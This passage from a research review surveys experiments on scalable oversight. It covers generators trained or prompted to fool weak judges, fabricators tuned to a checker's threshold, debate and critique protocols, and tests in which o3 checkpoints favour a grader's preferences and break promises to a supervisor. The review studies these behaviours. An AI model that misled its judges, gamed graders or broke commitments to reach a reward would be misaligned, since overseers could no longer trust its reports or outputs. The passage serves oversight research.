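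With the biased judge, the motive to mislead cut the search's true score from 2.25 to 1.16, and critiques did not help. A critic can point to the right bad word, but this judge will still misjudge how close the word is to the clue. Much of this follows from the game's design, in which each form of oversight either fully covers a given flaw or does not cover it at all. The generator had this motive but the critic did not, so the experiment did not test collusion between them. Experiments with current models, where critics can be wrong or misleading, are a better test of critiques.

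In another arrangement, the generator again named its target words but had no critic, which makes this a form of consultancy. With the negligent judge, the motive to mislead lowered the search's true score by 1.07 and the trained model's by only 0.35. The judge was equally negligent in both cases, but the training may not have found the weaknesses that the search found. The researchers aren't sure why the search exploited the judges more, but they suspect that it could take advantage of noise in the embedding model. A developer who trains a model to fool a judge and sees little damage therefore has only weak evidence that the judge is sound.

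#### How far the game generalises

Each figure for the trained model comes from one training run, so nobody knows how much it would vary between runs. The gap of 1.05 is large compared with most of the differences in the study, but the small changes, such as the one from 2.95 to 2.87, could be due to chance.

The flaws are also unusually simple. Each is a few lines of code that make the same kind of mistake in every game, and the generator gets thousands of chances to learn it. A language model or a person judging research plans has many flaws that nobody has listed, some of which may be harder to exploit. Developers also could not easily repeat the experiment on such a task, because computing the reward requires a reference judge that gives the true score.

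The game may understate the danger in one respect, because it still rewards the generator for a high score from the judge, while a schemer might need only a passing score. One commenter on the study suggested having the generator minimise true quality while keeping the judge's score above a set threshold, and expected this to produce different results, including more exploitation of the lazy judge.

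### More checks against a deliberate fabricator

If a motive makes individual answers worse, an obvious response is to check each answer more often. The rerun experiment in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* tested this against deliberately fabricated claims. The checker reran a question-answering step one, three or five times and measured how far the claimed answer was in meaning from each new answer. It accepted the claimed answer if the median distance was at most 0.608. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 away.

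Some of the false claims were answers copied from unrelated questions, and others were confident false answers to the question asked. The rest came from adaptive fabricators that knew the rule and used their own reruns to choose among several false answers. The table also includes a second rule, which sets a separate threshold for each question based on how much the reruns differ from each other.

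| Claims | Rejected after 1 rerun | After 3 | After 5 | After 5, with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Copied from an unrelated question | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| False answers to the question asked | 3 of 29 | 3 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answers aimed at the fixed threshold | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
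| False answers aimed at the separate thresholds | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Against the fabricator that aimed at the fixed threshold, the checker caught three of 15 false answers with one rerun and two of 15 with three or five reruns.

Repetition reduces variance but not bias, as with a judge that makes the same error every time. Here the bias is in the distance measure, which places two texts on the same subject close together even when they contradict each other. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, yet its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115.

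Taking the median of several independent readings makes the more likely verdict even more likely. Suppose each reading of a false claim has a 20% chance of landing above the rejection threshold. The rejection rate then falls to 10% with three readings and 6% with five. If the chance per reading is 60%, the rate rises instead, to 65% with three readings and 68% with five.

Fifteen trials are too few to show that extra reruns made detection worse, since the results differ by only one answer. The study's estimated range for the true detection rate is 7% to 45% with one rerun and 4% to 38% with five. Five reruns could therefore catch a third of such answers, or catch more of them than one rerun would. The argument about bias is stronger than this count, and it also fits the results for the 29 ordinary fabrications, where the count fell from three to two.

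Knowing the checker's fixed threshold didn't visibly help the fabricator either. The checker caught about the same small share of false answers whether or not the fabricator had aimed at the threshold, because it was loose enough to pass almost any answer on the right subject. When a judge is this lenient, careful deception has little advantage over careless deception. The study has no comparison group of honest mistakes, so it can't show how either kind of deception compares with ordinary error.

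Changing the rule helped far more than adding reruns. With separate thresholds and the same five reruns, the checker caught 19 of the 29 ordinary fabrications, while the best fixed threshold that still accepted every honest answer would have caught nine. A fabricator that aimed at the new rule had to guess its target, because the checker draws its reruns only after the fabricator has committed to an answer. But knowing the exact threshold wouldn't have helped in eight of the 11 cases where the checker caught this fabricator, because the fabricator's own estimate of its distance was already over the limit.

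The new rule does need several reruns, but for a different reason. It uses them to estimate the normal spread of answers, and with only three reruns it wrongly rejected three of the 15 honest answers.

### Persuasion without a choice of answer

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a motive to mislead adds little harm beyond ordinary error. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. Only the explanation accompanying each answer varied. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and explanations. In one condition it wrote a plain justification, and in another it used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

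On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 29.7% with a plain explanation, and 29.9% with a persuasive one. They accepted 76.7% of the correct answers without an explanation and 87.4% with either kind. The ratio of the average true-acceptance rate to the average false-acceptance rate fell from 1.33 without explanations to about 1.24 with plain ones and 1.25 with persuasive ones. Trying harder to persuade made no difference on average, and the techniques that raters found more rhetorical were no more effective than the others.

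Cai and colleagues' experiment is larger and more recent than the Codenames study, and its judges are real models, but it varies a narrower kind of motive. GPT-5.4 mini was told to be persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong, but was not told to get wrong answers accepted. More importantly, it could change only the wording around the answers, so the mix of answers stayed fixed. In Codenames, the generator chose the answer, and the motive to mislead did great damage. Together, the two experiments suggest that a schemer gains more from choosing which wrong answer to give than from arguing for it more cleverly.

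A generator could also gain more than the average over 41 techniques suggests if it used the one that works best on its particular judge. The judges differed considerably in which techniques affected them most, so the generator would need detailed information about its judge.

Cai and colleagues included 70 easy questions for which GPT-5.4 mini gave a wrong answer on purpose. Persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected these answers from 84% to 77%. Cai and colleagues didn't test plain explanations on the same questions, so it's unclear how much of the drop was due to persuasion.

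Ordinary optimisation can also do so much damage that a motive to mislead would add little. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on a fixed judge's verdicts, with no reward for misleading it. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 33% to 25%. Anyone who saw only these results could easily mistake them for deliberate deception.

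### A motive that comes with instructions

Roger's experiment and Codenames both combine the motive to mislead with the knowledge needed to act on it. Roger's selection rule uses a strong score to identify the worse solutions. The Codenames search uses the scores of both the flawed judge and the flawless one, and the trained model's reward is based on both scores throughout training. A scheming generator in actual use would have to acquire that knowledge itself, so the added harm in these experiments comes from the motive and the knowledge combined.

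Llama-2 7B had to learn the judge's habits by trial and error over hundreds of training steps. A more capable model might not need that training if it could infer a judge's weaknesses from a description of the task, or from having seen many similar judges. Results from a small model in a word game can't show how often that would work.

The researchers also set the strength of the generators' motive to mislead. Models can behave differently when the motive comes from their situation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares models instructed to deceive with models that only face conflicting incentives. In a check on three open models across eight domains, the models deceived more often when instructed to, whichever model graded the transcripts. Experiments that impose a motive may therefore overstate how often a model would act on one,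 even if they correctly measure the harm when it does.

A real schemer could also mislead the judge more selectively. The trained Codenames model has the same incentive in every game, which is why its average score falls by more than one word. If it misled the judge in only one game in 100, and lost the same amount in each of those games, its average true score would fall by about 0.01 words. A test of 4,096 games would probably miss a drop that small, even with a flawless judge.

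## Whether proofs and opponents protect weak judges in experiments

The theorems about proofs and debate assume a judge that follows a sound rule, or debaters good enough to expose a false step. In experiments, the judges are small neural networks, language models and people with limited time. Nobody has proved that these judges are sound, so researchers can only measure how often they accept wrong answers, and the result depends on where the wrong answers come from. Some researchers train a model to mislead the judge, some instruct a model to do so, and others collect mistakes that a model made without trying to mislead.

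### Training a judge against provers that try to fool it

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) turned the prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues into a training method for language models. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover had to write solutions that a small judge would accept, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The judge in the main runs was about a thousandth of the prover's size.

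Each round has two steps. The researchers first train a fresh judge to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train a fresh prover against that judge by reinforcement learning. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and a solution that scores above the batch average earns

reward = ±(judge's score − average score of the batch)

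The sign is plus if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and minus if it doesn't. Every other solution earns −1. Only the training data changes between rounds, so if later judges are harder to fool, it is because they were trained on earlier attempts to fool them.

Later judges were harder to fool. With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Since the two roles shared one set of weights, interference between them might have caused the delay. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers, using three different rewards, and these also took longer to fool judges from later rounds. When the judge was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against judges from any round after the initial one. Judges a thousandth of the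 prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

The judges also became better at selection. Kirchner and colleagues gave each round's judge equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from that round's helpful prover. The solution the judge scored highest was more often correct in later rounds.

These results show how much training an attacker needs, not the judge's worst-case false-acceptance rate. An attack that fails in 8,000 training steps might succeed in 80,000, or a different kind of attack might succeed sooner. In the Codenames experiment, a simple search exploited some judges more than a trained model did. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a judge against every possible sneaky prover.

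A judge trained this way can also learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. By the end of the first round, a tiny classifier could tell almost perfectly which role had written a solution, so the judge could score well on style alone. By the last round, the classifier was close to guessing. Under another reward, which put the correctness required by the role ahead of persuasiveness, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart and the judges didn't become steadily harder to fool. A scheming generator would have no reason to write in the sneaky prover's recognisable style, so a judge that relied on style would give little protection against it.

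### The effect on people, and the cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues also asked whether solutions that a small judge can check are easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected about 16,000 judgements. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. The contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check from round to round. By the end they were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

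The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy fell as the sneaky prover advanced through the rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the decline is real, the method that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model better at misleading people.

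The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss in accuracy called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies in the 2024 study at 60% and 80%. They try to avoid this loss by using separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. The solver learns only to find the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution in a form the judge can check, but must keep the solver's answer. During training, a sneaky translator receives the correct answer and argues for a wrong one.

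Kim and Lee prove that if the judge commits to its strategy first, the equilibria of this game are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the judge is complete and sound. They test the method on grade-school math with a solver and translator built on Llama-2 7B and a judge built on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
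| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both, as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the single prover probably exaggerates the benefit, because that prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the single prover's low score.

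The paper gives less evidence that the judge became safer. It reports two rounds of training, and the sneaky translator needed more steps in the second. It doesn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The solver also chooses the answer, so if it is scheming and picks a wrong one, a faithful translator will present that answer and the judge will have to catch the error.

### A language model told to defend wrong answers

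A much cheaper test is to tell a model to mislead a judge with no special training. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) did this in September 2026 with two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The prover gives an answer and supporting claims. In each of up to 12 rounds, the judge can accept or reject the argument, or challenge its weakest part.

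The test used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA science questions. The prover, Sonnet 4.6, received the correct answer to each question and an instruction to defend a wrong one. The judge, Haiku 4.5, was not told about the instruction and accepted the wrong answer in 12 of the 198 runs (6.1%). In a second condition, the prover was also told that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep its defence convincing. Haiku 4.5 then accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%).

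An exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.307, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Together, the p-value and the two totals imply that the judge accepted wrong answers to three questions in both conditions, to nine only in the first and to 15 only in the second. A prover that made one attempt of each kind would therefore have succeeded on 27 questions, or 13.6%.

Two unrelated sets of failures would have shared about one question. These shared three, which suggests that Haiku 4.5 has few fixed blind spots on these questions and a good deal of random error. Redrawing helps a schemer most when errors are random. If each attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time, ten attempts would get a wrong answer accepted on up to 61% of questions, though on fewer if the failures cluster on certain questions.

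All these figures are lower bounds on the worst-case false-acceptance rate, because Zhang and colleagues tried only two prompts, which they stress don't cover every adaptive prover. Sonnet 4.6 also had no training against this judge and no record of which defences had worked before. The 9.1% figure is itself uncertain, because 18 successes in 198 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 14%.

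### The same judge on honest mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also report what Haiku 4.5 did when Sonnet 4.6 was trying to answer correctly. Sonnet's first answer was wrong on 47 of the 198 questions, and Haiku accepted seven of them (14.9%) unchanged. The judge therefore accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate ones.

This doesn't mean that deception is easier to catch than error. Honest mistakes occur on questions that are hard for the prover, which are probably hard for the judge too. The deceptive prover had to defend a wrong answer on every question, including many that Haiku 4.5 could probably have answered alone. A fairer comparison would use only the 47 questions that Sonnet got wrong. A schemer that could choose when to mislead would presumably choose questions like those.

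The table shows how much question difficulty matters. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by experts, and these runs used 513 of its multiple-choice questions. The last column is the ratio of true to false acceptances, which must exceed one for selection to help.

| Prover and judge | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
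| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |

On the harder questions, Haiku 4.5 accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, so its verdicts were useless for selection even though nobody was trying to mislead it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims and may challenge only those it partly understands. They didn't run the deceptive prover on these questions, so the 6.1% and 9.1% come from questions on which the judge was fairly competent.

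Haiku 4.5 also chooses what to challenge and when to stop, so the experiment doesn't test a proof system. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee only for a stricter procedure, in which each check has a known chance of exposing an error, whatever the prover replies. In their example, a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and a person reviews it by checking one at random each time. Suppose the schedule breaks one requirement and the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly. Each check then has a guaranteed chance of only 0.9% of exposing the fault, and the review needs more than 300 passed checks to guarantee at most a 5% chance of accepting the schedule. Each check also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. The procedure is therefore practical only where a single check is likely to expose an error, as in Freivalds' test.

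### One adviser or two

In consultancy, a single model argues for its answer to the judge, without the opponent that debate provides. Most experiments assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and tell it to persuade the judge either way. The consultant therefore tries to mislead the judge in half the cases, but only because the researchers told it to.

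Because of this design, a judge's accuracy gives the gap between its two acceptance rates:

accuracy = ½ × (true-acceptance rate) + ½ × (1 − false-acceptance rate)

so the true-acceptance rate exceeds the false-acceptance rate by 2 × accuracy − 1. A judge that always believes its consultant scores 50%, and the gap is zero.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested this with people arguing about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The consultancy figure means that judges believed truthful consultants 48 percentage points more often than untruthful ones. Debate did not improve accuracy over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

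Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models in a similar task. The advisers could read the story and the judge couldn't, but a tool checked whether quotations came from the text.

| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

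The language-model judge was 54% accurate in consultancy, so its acceptance rate was only eight percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it accepted 80% of right answers, for example, it also accepted 72% of wrong ones. In debate, it chose the wrong answer 24% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-N to make the advisers more persuasive. An adviser wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a model that couldn't read the story picked the one most likely to convince the judge. With a single consultant, this made judges less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for right answers, which leaves selection less room to improve those arguments. With two debaters, selection made judges more accurate, because the advantage of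 arguing for the right answer grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

So the same selection pressure that made a lone adviser more dangerous made a pair of opponents more informative. This is good evidence for debate, since one side of each debate was trying to get a wrong answer accepted. But the other side was also trying its best to win, so these experiments provide no evidence about debaters that collude.

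Discarding low-confidence verdicts is a further safeguard. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Users who can leave some questions unanswered can therefore roughly halve the error rate.

Khan and colleagues note that their models had training that favours honesty, so it is unclear how well debate would work with deceptive ones. They also note that without the quotation tool, a debater could invent a version of the story that supported the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way to tell.

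### When the judge can see all the evidence

A debater who can quote a hidden text helps the judge by giving it information it lacks. This differs from helping a judge that has all the information but can't work out what it implies. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied both situations using nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The advisers were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models.

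Debate beat consultancy on every task. Against the more demanding baseline of a judge with no adviser, debate helped when the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't, though not as much as letting the judge read the text. When the judge already had all the information, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage. Using best-of-N to select more persuasive arguments made little difference in this study, in contrast to the results of Khan and colleagues.

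Kenton and colleagues also let the advisers choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use models. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. The judge's true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates were therefore similar, and asking it whether to trust the consultant didn't help. The consultant was defending the answer it believed, so it wasn't scheming.

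When the first debater had an opponent, the judge followed that debater's choice less often. The judge did slightly worse when the choice was right and much better when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges might do better if developers trained them to judge debates, because most training prepares models to answer questions directly.

### When a critic helps

The mixed results of 2024 left open why debate helps some judges and not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) addressed this question with more recent models. In its debates, a proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

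The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Elasky and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they compute

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each verdict, precision is how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict, and recall is how often it gives that verdict when it should. Macro-F1 is the average of the two verdicts' F1 scores, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores poorly. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

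The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy, in points out of 100. The last two columns instead show how a single statement from the critic changed the judge's acceptance rates relative to seeing the solution alone.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
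| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In the first pairing, a simpler judge prompt improved consultancy and cut debate's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, so the result depends partly on the judge's instructions. Counting both prompts, the gains in the three pairings where debate helped range from about 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often with debate than with consultancy, by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and rejected correct solutions about as often.

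The Opus pairing shows why a higher macro-F1 doesn't always mean better protection. Opus 4.5 accepted too few solutions when it saw them on their own. The critic's statement led it to accept many more correct solutions, but also some more wrong ones. It judged better overall, but a user worried about deception might have preferred its stricter judgments without the statement.

#### Two conditions for a gain

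Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. The first is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good at this as the judge. Like all the others, those critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this didn't help a judge that could check about as well alone.

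The second condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had worked through the evidence itself. With a critic present, the judges in the successful pairings did this in 91–100% of the transcripts. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges mostly summarised the disagreement without settling it.

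The explanation is a hypothesis because the study had only five pairings. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, and the other two met neither condition, so the study can't show which condition matters more or whether general ability explains both.

Another result fits the first condition. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate worked as well as before, but the stronger judge did better on its own. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

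In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Developers selecting answers could therefore use one critique per candidate and skip the rebuttals.

Each proposer in this study gave the best solution it could and defended it, so the drop in false acceptances applies to honest mistakes rather than deliberate deception. The critics were also trying to be accurate. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critics' own, which suggests that almost all of the protection comes from the critic. Most of it would probably disappear if the critic colluded with a scheming proposer.

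### People who expect the model to be right

Judges have good reason to be suspicious in experiments where the adviser is wrong half the time, but in practice people mostly use models that are usually right. In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the model advising them was usually but not always correct. None of the methods they tested gave an overall advantage, although showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants searched online before deciding, and became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

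A schemer could benefit from this tendency without being especially persuasive. If it answers honestly nearly all the time, people come to expect correct answers, and checking a rare wrong answer may then make them more confident in it.

When a generator is usually right, a judge can be useful even if it is right less often than the generator. Suppose a generator is right 95% of the time, and judges reach the right verdict in 88% of debates, as people did in the study by Khan and colleagues. Suppose also that the judges are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. A user who accepted every answer would be right more often than these judges. But relying on the judges would reduce the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 5% to about 0.7%, while rejecting 12% of the right answers. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer could do serious harm.

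### Which protections have faced deliberate deception

The table sorts the protections by the source of the wrong answers in the tests.

| Protection | Source of the wrong answers | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training the judge against sneaky provers | A model trained to fool that judge | None |
| Questioning by an ordinary language model | A model told to defend a wrong answer, and honest mistakes | None |
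| Debate with assigned sides | A model told to argue for the wrong answer | Told to win |
| Debate where one side chooses its answer | Honest mistakes | Told to win |
| One critique from a copy of the proposer | Honest mistakes | Tries to be accurate |

Only the first of these was tested against an adversary that learned from the judge's verdicts, and those tests used grade-school math problems with known answers. The other deceptive models were following a prompt, so their results show what a capable model can do without practice against that particular judge.

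Debate with assigned sides has done well against models that argue for wrong answers, mainly when the debaters can point to evidence the judge lacks. On tasks where the judge can see everything, the best recent results for critics come from experiments with honest proposers. Researchers could test these critics against deception fairly easily by telling Elasky and colleagues' proposers to submit and defend wrong solutions while leaving the critics and judges unchanged.

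A harder test would also tell the critic to let some of those solutions pass. None of these experiments included an opponent that would lose on purpose or a generator that could choose which questions to mislead on. Both could happen if a scheming generator were judged with the help of a copy of itself.

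## Whether present models act on what they believe a judge rewards

In the experiments on deception so far, researchers supplied the motive through a prompt or a reward. Models may also learn during ordinary training to tailor their outputs to the judge. People often confuse three claims about this. The first is that a model is aware of its judge, meaning that something in its processing tracks who or what will score the output. The second is that it is reward-seeking, meaning that its behaviour depends on what it believes the judge rewards. The third and strongest is that it is scheming, meaning that it pleases the judge to protect a goal its developers didn't intend.

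| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is aware of its judge | Written reasoning about grading, or internal activity that tracks it | High scores, which a model can earn without any concept of a grader |
| The model is reward-seeking | Its behaviour changes when only its belief about the judge changes | Awareness, since a model can notice a grader and ignore it |
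| The model is scheming | It consistently favours some other goal when it believes no judge can interfere | Reward-seeking, since a model may want approval for its own sake |

### Models that reason about their graders

There is good evidence that present models are aware of graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) studied checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two checkpoints wrote about what a grader would reward in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such actions without writing about what the grader would reward. In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, stray text suggested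 that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

Signs of grader awareness can also appear in a model's internal activity when the model writes nothing about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, classes both findings as grader awareness and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

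### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it usually produces the same answers as doing what the developers want. The answers differ only where the grader rewards something else. An obvious test is to tell the model in its prompt that the grader has some odd preference and see whether it complies, but a capable model may not believe the prompt, or may recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user, which either a reward-seeker or an obedient model might do.

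Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the models to change their beliefs. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers a certain coding style. They had a language model expand the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook passages, then trained the model under test on them. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model has no such behaviour to imitate.

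Early versions of the experiment failed in an instructive way. A model that learned of the grader's preference might adopt the style because it inferred that users wanted it too. The researchers call this belief transfer. To get round it, they wrote documents that set the grader against another party, and trained two copies of each model on opposite versions. For a coding feature f,

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the opposite − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite and the other party prefers f

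If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the other party has more influence. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because a model could ignore both parties or give them equal weight.

The raw gap cannot grow much when a feature is almost always or almost never present, so the researchers use the difference in log-odds for most comparisons. The log-odds of a rate R are log(R/(1 − R)).

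They chose three features on which nobody could call either option wrong:

- building a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or in a loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or stopping at the first error

The other parties were the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it while coding. The documents devoted the same amount of text to each party. The researchers also compared the parties other than the grader with each other, to see whether a model was just becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described.

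#### Does the gap measure the right thing?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and training it to please users worked least well. That is plausible, and the training did move the gap towards users, but the result suggests that changes in the gap are more reliable than its absolute size.

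A better check used two models that the researchers hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had rewarded them for passing coding tests, and they had learned to pass without solving the tasks. On the list-comprehension feature in short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15, and Redwood's independent impression was that the training had affected this model less. None of the documents mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the training seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

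### A growing gap over one training run

The main experiment followed o3 through a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. At each of four checkpoints, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap grew from the first checkpoint to the last in all three comparisons that involved the grader, and changed little in the others. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on everyday programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

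Højmark and colleagues tested whether the growth came from later checkpoints absorbing or recalling the documents better, and found that it did not. They also tested several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and none accounted for the growth. The flat comparisons alone could not have ruled out better recall, because if the model had favoured the grader from the start, better recall would widen the gap with the grader without changing comparisons between evenly matched parties. The larger uncertainty is that all of this comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks.

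#### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. One copy learned that the grader rewards completion at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the broken-promises test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

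| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. In a second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, the effect was also small early in training and large later.

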